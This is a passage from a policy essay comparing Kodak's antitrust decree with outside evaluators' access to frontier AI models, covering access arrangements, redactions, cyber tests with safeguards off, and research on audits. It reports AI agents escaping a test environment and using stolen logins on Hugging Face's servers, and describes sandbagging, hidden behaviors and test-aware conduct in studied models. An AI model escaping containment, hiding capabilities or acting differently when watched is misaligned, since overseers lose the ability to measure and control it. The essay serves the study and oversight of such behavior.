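Sellers often defend a tie by saying that other companies' products would damage theirs. The U.S. Supreme Court has usually answered that the seller can publish a quality standard and allow any product that meets it. The hospital in *Jefferson Parish* claimed that using one firm gave it round-the-clock coverage and better-maintained equipment. The Court refused to depart from its earlier cases because nobody had found that written standards would have worked less well.

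The courts have made an exception for young businesses. Jerrold Electronics, which sold early community television antenna systems, required customers to buy the complete system with installation and repairs. A court accepted this because a badly assembled system might have failed and hurt the company's reputation. But this justification can stop applying once the business is established. The *Jefferson Parish* majority wrote that even if a new hospital had needed an exclusive contract to attract Roux in 1971, it no longer had that reason by 1976.

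By this reasoning, a developer would have to explain why setting rules for evaluators would not protect it as well as excluding them. If evaluators use the developer's own computers to test a model without safeguards, vetting, supervision and a contract might well be enough. A contract cannot undo the theft of a copy of the weights, so security is a better reason for refusing to release a copy than for refusing all deeper testing. A developer worried about incompetent testers could set qualifications, as long as people outside its own staff could meet them.

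### Harm to people outside the market

Even a successful tying claim would address a different harm from the one that worries most advocates of AI evaluation. Antitrust law protects buyers from the effects of lost competition, which for Kodak's customers meant paying too much and waiting too long for their pictures. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers or make a dangerous pathogen, many of the victims will never have bought anything from its developer.

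Suppose a $1 million test would catch a flaw that would otherwise cost the developer and its customers $300,000 and everyone else $50 million. The test is worth doing, but a developer that considers only its own business will skip it. More competition does not solve this, and may make it worse if developers cut testing to match a rival's price or release date. Evaluators paid by developers may also compete to please the companies they are testing, whereas photofinishers competed to please the people who wanted the pictures.

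The Court made a similar distinction in the hospital case. It acknowledged that the hospital's policy might raise questions of medical ethics, but that did not make it a restraint of trade. Who may sue is also in question. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Decides Major Monopolization Case* notes that Justice John Paul Stevens would have dismissed the *Trinko* suit because the law firm was only a customer of the competitor that Verizon had allegedly mistreated. The victim of an AI-assisted attack is even further removed from any market in evaluations.

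Liability law can help such victims by making a careless developer pay, which may also encourage developers to test. But victims have to prove what caused their injury, and the damage may exceed what the company can afford. Liability also does not by itself give an outsider the right to examine a model before anyone is hurt.

A statute can require independent evaluation without proof of market power. It can cover a developer with 2 percent of the market if its model is dangerous enough, and it can specify who chooses the evaluator and who sees the results. Congress similarly required telephone companies to share their networks in 1996, a duty the Sherman Act did not impose. Requiring independent evaluation by law would also create the separate demand for evaluation that a tying claim now lacks. If a dominant developer then sold its model only to customers who bought the required evaluation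 from its own subsidiary, other evaluators would have a complaint much closer to the photofinishers' complaint against Kodak.

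## What access outside evaluators have now

Few outside evaluators have a legal right to test a frontier model, so most get whatever access a developer agrees to give. That access has grown since 2025, and some evaluators now work inside a developer's offices. But the developer still chooses its evaluators and often keeps the right to cut parts of their reports.

### Eight developers in November 2025

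In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, compared outside testing at eight developers. Much of its information came from the companies' own survey answers.

| Developer and model | Who tested | Longest access before release | Deepest access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Not given | Pre-release versions | After company review |
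| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named groups | 2 to 3 weeks | Model not trained to refuse | After company review, or freely for independent tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed groups | 3 to 5 weeks | Safety filters off | Google wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed groups | More than 5 weeks | Model not trained to refuse | After company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese government academy | Not given | Model not trained to refuse | Freely after release |
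| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | None mentioned | – | – | – |

Safety filters are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. With the filters off, a model may still refuse a dangerous request because it was trained to. Three developers had gone further than Google by sharing versions without that training, often called "helpful-only" models.

The survey results look better than the finding by Brundage and colleagues that most outside evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025. Both can be true because the survey recorded the deepest access each company had given to anyone. A developer that shared a helpful-only model with one trusted group and gave eight others ordinary accounts would get the same entry in the table as one that shared the helpful-only model with all nine.

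xAI reported the longest access and one of the deepest, but it did not name its evaluators, so nobody outside can ask them whether the description is fair. OpenAI named all of its groups, and METR published its full report on GPT-5. For judging whether the tests were any good, I would put more weight on OpenAI's three weeks than on xAI's five.

Companies also controlled how the findings reached the public. Google DeepMind let its paid testers choose their methods, but its own experts rated how serious the problems were and wrote the reports. OpenAI had the final say on which parts of outside reports went into its system card, the safety document it publishes with a model.

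OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 ended after its own staff were already using the model widely, whereas xAI and Z.ai said theirs ended before that point. The timing matters if a model can do damage before its release, because a test that ends just before the public launch comes too late to prevent it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had got out of a test environment and used stolen logins to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

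### A hacking test with the safeguards off

Government testers have had some of the deepest access in 2026. On December 1, the UK's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a study of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. An ordinary customer could not have run this test, because the safeguards might have stopped the models from attempting the tasks.

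The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers considered likely attacks, had the security design reviewed, and did not plant a way in. The institute's older test networks were easier because they were small and undefended, and the model started with some access to them.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Although the sample is small, this is strong evidence of a high success rate, because a model that succeeded 78 percent of the time would have only about a 5 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78^12).

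That calculation applies only to the test conditions, in which no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute's results are also weak evidence about the public version, which has its safeguards on. Even so, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had told organizations to reassess their resilience now.

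The setup error shows that independent testers make mistakes too. Readers know about it because the institute disclosed it. Most of them could not have run the test or found the error themselves.

Private firms tested OpenAI's new models as well. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top "elite" category. Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels may not match what is difficult for an AI.

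An evaluation's result can depend on which version of a model the evaluator receives. Earlier in 2026, the AI Security Institute tested a newer checkpoint (a saved version from training) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the institute's two older test networks. The checkpoint solved one network in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. No model had solved the second network before, so an institute with access only to the older checkpoint would have continued to report it as unsolved.

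### METR inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows how quickly voluntary access can deepen. For an October 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage risk (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). A year later, six METR employees had desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices and could use its internal tools.

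Anthropic announced the new arrangement on October 15, 2026, and calls it "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the company can still require METR to remove some sensitive findings.

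The power to redact mattered a great deal in METR's study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results.

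METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relied mainly on an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

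Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic explained that the information could speed up other developers.

That reason is plausible, since a competitor would like to know which research methods are working. But Anthropic alone decided what to remove. The 1948 judgment on Kodak's movie film, a separate settlement from the 1954 decree, handled a similar problem differently. The auditor could tell Kodak only the royalty a licensee owed, but the licensee could not edit the figure.

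METR did negotiate one useful protection, the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so the public at least knows how much it has to take on trust.

Anthropic also limited what METR looked at. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, and METR had not reached a conclusion. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, even though their access was described as employee-like.

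By contrast, Anthropic cut nothing from a review two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback. The reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had less confidential information to reveal. A long list of redactions can therefore be a sign that an evaluator saw a lot of confidential information.

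METR has criticized Anthropic while working closely with it. METR (2026) found in May that an Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

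### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organization. The researchers were later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On October 9, OpenAI called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not publicly say what information was involved.

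The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak wrote that the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

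These accounts are partly compatible. A company can welcome an evaluator and still restrict what its staff may send, and an employee can break those restrictions while trying to help the evaluator. An outsider cannot tell whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the three shared and what OpenAI's procedures were.

The researchers feared that communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Whoever was right, an engineer who is unsure what she may tell METR now has a reason to say less. Kodak's decree ordered the company to send advisers and answer questions, so a Kodak engineer who helped a competitor was carrying out a court order. An AI company's employee usually has only the company's permission, and may not know exactly what it covers.

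### Testing without an agreement

Anyone with an account can test a public model within the developer's terms of service, but red-teaming looks like misuse. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will help with a cyberattack has to ask it for that help. The developer's monitoring may flag the request as an attempt to get past safeguards, and the developer may suspend the account. If a university group also uses the account for other work, the suspension could interrupt that work too.

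Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers' terms and enforcement discouraged good-faith research, because researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action. They considered the companies' own programs for researchers a poor substitute for independent access, because the companies chose who took part.

Researchers have proposed two protections for outside evaluators. Under a legal safe harbor, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who tested in good faith and followed its rules for disclosing problems. A technical safe harbor would protect those researchers from having their accounts suspended, for example by letting universities or other trusted bodies vet them and by giving suspended researchers a way to appeal. The promise not to sue is of little use by itself, because researchers can't test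 a model if they lose their accounts.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) recommends a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programs that cover more than conventional security bugs, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. A trick that defeats one developer's safeguards may work on others too, so telling only one of them leaves the rest exposed.

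Some developers have since partly addressed the 2024 criticisms. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators who independently test a released model can publish without the company's approval, and Z.ai also allows publication after release. But a developer that permits publication may still suspend an evaluator's account because of the testing. Developers also revise their terms often, so the 2024 criticisms do not show what a particular company allows today.

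Downloadable weights avoid much of this trouble. A researcher can run Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1 on her own computers, where the developer cannot suspend her access. This makes the blank entries for those two companies in the 2025 comparison less worrying, at least for tests after release. Alibaba did not offer the weights of Qwen3-Max for download.

### Who pays, and who chooses

Evaluators' funding differs. The British government funds its institute, and Google DeepMind pays its outside testers. METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing data.

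Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

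Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It is hard to judge how well Accenture meets these criteria. Accenture helps companies and governments adopt AI, which gives it a commercial reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer. A nonprofit that sells no AI services would not have this incentive to be lenient, though the incentive does not mean Accenture's tests are wrong.

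Even an evaluator who takes no fee can depend on the developer for access. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Such conflicts will probably be common, because developers want to hire the people best able to evaluate frontier models.

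Developers can distort results by choosing who evaluates them, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose four competent evaluators would put the chance of a serious flaw at 2, 4, 6 and 8 percent because they differ in how cautious they are. A developer that knows this can hire the one who will say 2 percent. The public would then see only that estimate, although the average of the four is 5 percent.

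METR's criticism of Anthropic is good evidence that a developer does not always choose the most lenient evaluator. It is weaker evidence about developers in general, because Anthropic invited an organization known for publishing its disagreements, and a company with more to hide might have chosen differently.

### The developers' case for voluntary testing

Developers have practical reasons to prefer arrangements they can adjust. The Frontier Model Forum argues that the right kind of outside assessment depends on how close a model is to a dangerous capability. Checking a few of the company's results may be enough for a model that is far from one, while a model near a threshold may need new tests by people with different methods. A uniform rule could assign scarce experts to the first model and leave too few for the second.

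Few organizations can evaluate frontier models securely, and few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Evaluators also lack common technical standards, so their results may not be comparable. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said of Anthropic's arrangement with METR that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

Repeating a developer's tests can also be expensive, and is sometimes impossible unless the developer reveals its methods. The Forum therefore wants evaluators to prove they can protect confidential information before they receive it, though someone other than the developer could vet them.

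The shortage of evaluators is a reason to introduce access requirements gradually, starting with the riskiest models, but it is not a convincing reason to keep access voluntary. Voluntary access may itself contribute to the shortage, because a firm has little reason to train specialists for work that a developer can cancel. Dynacolor invested in processing Kodak's film only after the decree made the work dependable. Accenture's planned investment similarly followed a developer's public commitment to bring in evaluators, although one company's commitment is less dependable than a court order.

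### Refusals that nobody publishes

The recent cases show that deep access is practical, at least for a few trusted organizations. OpenAI supplied models without their cyber safeguards, and Anthropic let outsiders examine internal data for eleven weeks. A developer that says such access is impossible now has to explain why its competitors were able to provide it.

Published reports don't show how often developers refuse access, because they come from evaluators who were admitted. They leave out evaluators who got no answer, rejected the terms, or never asked because they expected a refusal. The public usually learns how many evaluators a developer admitted but not how many applied, so it can't tell whether three were admitted out of three or out of thirty.

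The blank entries for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are ambiguous in the same way. They may mean that nobody outside the company tested the models before release, or that somebody did and the company did not disclose it. A developer with a veto can also block the publication of a finished report. Anthropic did not use its veto in October, since METR published the review, but a blocked review might have left no public trace.

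An evaluator turned down by an AI developer could publish the refusal, but has a reason not to if it hopes to be admitted next year. The developer has usually broken no promise by refusing, and it also has little to gain by mentioning it. Under the 1954 decree, Kodak had to license any laboratory that applied, so a rejected applicant could have complained that Kodak was breaking a court order.

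## What deeper access adds to a test, and what it puts at risk

Denying evaluators access matters only if they would have learned something from it. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues made the early case that outsiders need more than prompts and outputs. Later experiments support that view much more strongly for some kinds of access than for others.

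### Ten attempts or two hundred

The simplest thing a developer can grant is more use of the same model. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may fail at a task once and succeed the next time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2 percent of attempts, an evaluator who tries ten times has about an 18 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. With two hundred attempts, the chance is about 98 percent.

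Two hundred attempts can take a lot of time and money. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in to the AI Security Institute's test network took over five hours and cost about $50. At that rate, two hundred attempts would cost $10,000 and take 44 days if the evaluator ran them one at a time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the institute had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

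Some failures are much rarer, with harmful answers to some questions appearing only after 10,000 or more samples, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). An evaluator would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts. People query language models billions of times a day, so customers will eventually run into failures the evaluator missed. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities as low as one in a billion, which would require about three billion attempts for the same chance of seeing the failure.

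Slightly deeper access can sometimes replace all this sampling. Before choosing each word, a model calculates a probability for every candidate. If it gives the three words of an answer probabilities of 50, 20 and 20 percent in turn, it will produce that answer 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2 percent of the time. An evaluator who can see the probabilities learns this from one run.

The shortcut works only for an exact wording, and a model can phrase a dangerous answer in many ways. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) had to go back to repeated sampling because the target phrases could appear anywhere in a response. Better statistics can help. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) shifts sampling toward half-finished answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event. To use this method, an evaluator would need to resume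 half-finished answers, which an ordinary chat account may not allow.

### Ignorance or refusal

More attempts don't help if a safeguard blocks every one, because the chance of success is then zero however capable the model is. To measure that capability, the evaluator needs a helpful-only model with the filters off.

Seeing the model's reasoning also helps. Many models write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers may show customers only a summary. The full text may show a model working out an answer that it then withholds, or identifying the prompt as a test. Charnock and colleagues therefore value visible reasoning as a way to tell whether a model is refusing or is unable to answer. But a developer or an attacker could train a model to do badly without reasoning about it, and the text would then show no sign of this.

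None of this reveals much about how the developer built the model. The main danger is that a dishonest evaluator could ask a model without safeguards for help with a real attack.

### Training the model a little further

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, which researchers call unlearning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in a small Llama model. To test whether the knowledge was gone, they tried to recover it with five attacks that changed only the prompts and six that changed the model. The table gives scores on a multiple-choice test where guessing would get about 25 percent.

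| Version of the model | No attack | Best attack through prompts | Best attack on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator limited to prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed the knowledge. The version in the last row held up best, but its writing was often not fluent.

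Some of the recovery might have been new learning, because the researchers trained the models on biology papers. But it took so little training that new learning probably doesn't explain most of the recovery.

Fine-tuning tests are still relevant to a closed model, though a developer could object that its customers cannot retrain it. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and thieves could retrain a model if its weights leaked. Che and colleagues also found that models vulnerable to fine-tuning tended to be vulnerable to prompts too, and that fine-tuning usually recovered more capability than prompts did. Fine-tuning may therefore give a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompts could achieve.

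Fine-tuning can also expose sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest between two teams. One team prepared five versions of a larger Llama model. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The second team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how any of the models were trained.

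After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and monitoring activations, the second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

Yet training on a single correct example restored full performance in every sandbagging model. The team still did badly because the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. This matters less for most safety tests. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can help make a weapon needs to see its full performance, but doesn't need to know why it did badly at first.

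Five models are too few to estimate how often any of this would work. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model with a password may be easier to restore than one that underperforms without having been set up to do so.

### Looking inside

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, and access to its activations can help an evaluator check whether this has distorted a result. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a check on Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, an open model. Suppressing the internal pattern linked to this suspicion hardly changed the model's score for self-preservation bias, which suggests that suspicion had not distorted the original result. Strengthening the pattern lowered the score from 56.7 to 39.9 percent, so a model that did suspect a test could look much safer than it was.

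The researchers could not run this check on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is closed, or on DeepSeek-R1. Anyone can download R1, so the obstacle there was presumably technical.

Looking inside a model does not always help. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit them. An AI agent then tried to identify each behavior. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat and 58 percent with the best tool. That tool had a second model write many varied snippets of text for the target to continue, and did not use the target's internals.

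Tools that used the models' internals raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on one relatively easy group of models and made almost no difference on another. One tool meant to make models more honest cut overall success to 22.3 percent. The agent often underused its tools or could not tell useful signals from noise. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a human expert or a stronger model might have done better. Still, the result gives good reason to doubt that access to activations helps an evaluator much if they cannot interpret them. The best tool also needed more than an ordinary account, because the target model had to continue raw text outside the usual chat format.

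The case for examining the internals of closed frontier models is partly an extrapolation. All four of these experiments altered or inspected models with downloadable weights, most of which were far less capable than today's best models. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried full white-box access, meaning free use of a model's internals, on a closed model.

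An evaluator can have deeper access without receiving a copy of the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes "de facto" white-box access, which lets the evaluator run any analysis but not copy the model. A copy would reveal little more about the model, but it would make the evaluator more independent, because the developer could no longer watch or stop the tests. It would also carry the greatest risk of theft.

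### Documents, and two scales of access

Some facts are hard to learn from the model itself. A description of the training data shows which dangerous subjects the model may have learned. The developer's standing instructions to the model may explain why it failed a task. Internal test results show whether the developer found something that the evaluator missed. A developer that doesn't share those results can at least state that it found nothing of the kind. OpenAI gave METR such an assurance, but METR would have needed the results themselves to check it.

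The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each of which includes the one before:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, versions without safeguards, visible reasoning | Overview of training subjects, standing instructions, statements about internal tests | At least 20 |
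| AL2 | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, responses of safety filters | Detailed test methods, settings used in the product | At least 20 |
| AL3 | Activations, custom forms of training, the filters themselves | Contents of training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 |

They call the first level black-box, but it gives more access than an ordinary customer's account. They think developers could already provide the second level without much security risk. Based on the experiments, the second level seems to offer the best balance of benefit and risk, because it includes fine-tuning and the benefits of examining activations are less certain.

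More of one kind of access does not always make up for a lack of another. An evaluator with three days cannot read a thousand pages of test reports, and full details of the training data may not reveal a hidden trigger in the model.

The four audit levels of Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, reflect how little the auditor takes on trust. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length | Could detect | Could miss | Cost |
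|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Careless practices, cherry-picked results | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million a year |
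| 4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, even small hidden runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million a year |

An evaluator could reach the top of the first scale and stay near the bottom of the second. For example, a developer might give the evaluator access to every activation of its public model without disclosing a riskier model it runs internally. METR's interviews at Anthropic and its access to internal data there resemble the second level of audit. But that level also includes records of how the company allocates its computing power, and Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of one such allocation.

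### What could leak

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the security risks of different kinds of access. It was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, with support from Google, and draws on consultations with 39 experts. It rates permission to modify a model as the most dangerous kind of access and ordinary querying as one of the least. The ratings are expert judgments because companies disclose few incidents.

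The clearest precedent for a leak is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. This is the only incident Hurel and colleagues describe in which a model leaked after its developer shared it with outside researchers. The others mostly involve employees, contractors, customers or criminals. Meta had handed over copies of the model, so the incident is weak evidence about the risk of letting evaluators work on a developer's own servers.

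An evaluator can learn trade secrets without getting a model's weights. For example, an evaluator may work out details of the model's design from its word probabilities. Someone who tests models for several developers may also carry know-how from one to another without copying a document. The Kodak decree was meant to spread know-how among competitors, whereas a law on AI evaluation would normally be meant to prevent this.

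Test results can be dangerous too. A record of the prompts that got past a safety filter would help the developer fix the filter, but until it was fixed, the record would also help anyone who wanted to attack the model.

In distillation, a rival sends a model a large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. In 2025 OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models. OpenAI alleged misuse of the interface it sold to customers, not a break-in.

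Distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a developer's outputs, is a poor reason to keep evaluators out, because a rival can get those outputs by posing as a customer. Evaluators also send far fewer questions than the users of a popular service do. Sharing full reasoning and word probabilities is a more reasonable concern, because a rival may learn more from them than from finished answers. A developer could limit how much of this data each evaluator can collect.

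### Which protections evaluators have tried

Many of the safeguards that Hurel and colleagues propose are standard in computer security. Accounts would expire automatically, evaluators would log in with hardware keys, and contracts would require them to destroy sensitive data afterward. Tlaie and Farrell add more experimental methods. The table shows how far evaluators have used the main safeguards.

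| Protection | How it works | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Work at the developer's offices | Evaluators use equipment that the developer controls | METR at Anthropic |
| Restricted remote interface | Evaluators run approved tests but cannot copy the weights | Common for prompts, less so for deeper access |
| Secure enclave | Hardware isolates the test, so neither side sees the other's secrets | Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, on small systems not in commercial use |
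| Homomorphic encryption | The computer works on data without decrypting it | Far from ready for large language models in 2025 |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer proves a claim without revealing the data behind it | Proposals, untested on the largest models in 2025 |

Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site work but thought an international requirement for it was unfeasible, because governments would fear espionage and no global body could oversee it. They thought voluntary visits were possible, and METR's work at desks inside Anthropic supports this view, at least within one country.

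Some of the protections conflict. Hurel and colleagues want sessions logged and reviewed, which could help catch a thief. But a developer that reads the logs learns the test questions and could train its next model to answer them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that the developer cannot observe. A secure enclave might meet both needs, if it can handle a full-sized model. Otherwise, an outside body could keep the logs and open them only after a suspected breach.

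Confidentiality rules can also stop people from giving legitimate warnings. Tlaie and Farrell caution that legal safeguards should not weaken whistleblower protections, and the dismissals at OpenAI have made this concern more pressing.

### A roll of film and a hosted model

A photographer could give exposed film to any laboratory, and Kodak could not take it back. A laboratory with the right equipment, chemicals and instructions could develop the film without Kodak's help.

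A closed model stays on the developer's servers, which process every prompt. The developer can slow the evaluator down, suspend the account or replace the model with a newer version halfway through the test. The evaluator may not know whether the model under test is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors compare statistical "signatures" of the two.

A license and a manual would therefore help an evaluator less than they helped a photofinisher. The evaluator also needs a continuing service, with enough computing power, notice of changes, and access to old versions so that others can repeat the test. Kodak's duty to keep supplying chemicals is a closer parallel than its duty to license patents, although an evaluator cannot store a hosted model the way a laboratory could stock up on chemicals.

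A model is in some ways easier to share than film. Developing a roll uses it up, so a second laboratory cannot redo the work if the first one spoils it. Ten evaluators can test the same version of a model at once and compare their results. Kodak feared that other makers' film would contaminate its chemicals, but an evaluator's prompts leave a model's weights unchanged, and evaluators can fine-tune a separate copy.

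Theft is a bigger problem for AI, though. A laboratory that learned to process Kodachrome still could not make the film, whereas someone who copies a model's weights has the product itself and can run it without the developer's safeguards.

Downloadable models are much more like the roll of film, because the developer cannot interrupt a test. The best of them trail closed models by several months, according to *TamperBench* (2026). Anyone can strip out their safeguards, so a realistic test has to include altered versions. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release did not include such versions. The download normally leaves out the training data and the developer's internal test results. It usually arrives too late for an evaluator to prevent harm, since the developer cannot recall copies that other people already have.

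## What current laws and bills require, compared with the decree

If an AI developer turns an evaluator away, the evaluator usually has no legal right to access the model. The Kodak decree gave rights to any photofinisher that applied, whereas most AI laws and bills give them to a government or to an auditor the developer hires. The European Union's code of practice comes closest to helping outsiders directly, but it is voluntary.

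### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest power of access now in force. The Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models. *Article 92*, as published online by the Commission, lists two grounds for an evaluation. The office can check whether a developer is obeying the Act if the information it has already gathered is insufficient to tell. It can also investigate risks that might affect the whole EU, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The article does not require the office to test every model, or to test any model before release.

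A request for access must include reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. Article 101 of the Act caps those fines at 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

More detailed rules took effect on August 10, 2026. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may request source code, the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and permission to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It may also request every level of access that the developer's own employees have. On paper, this goes beyond METR's access at Anthropic, where the company decided what the evaluators could see.

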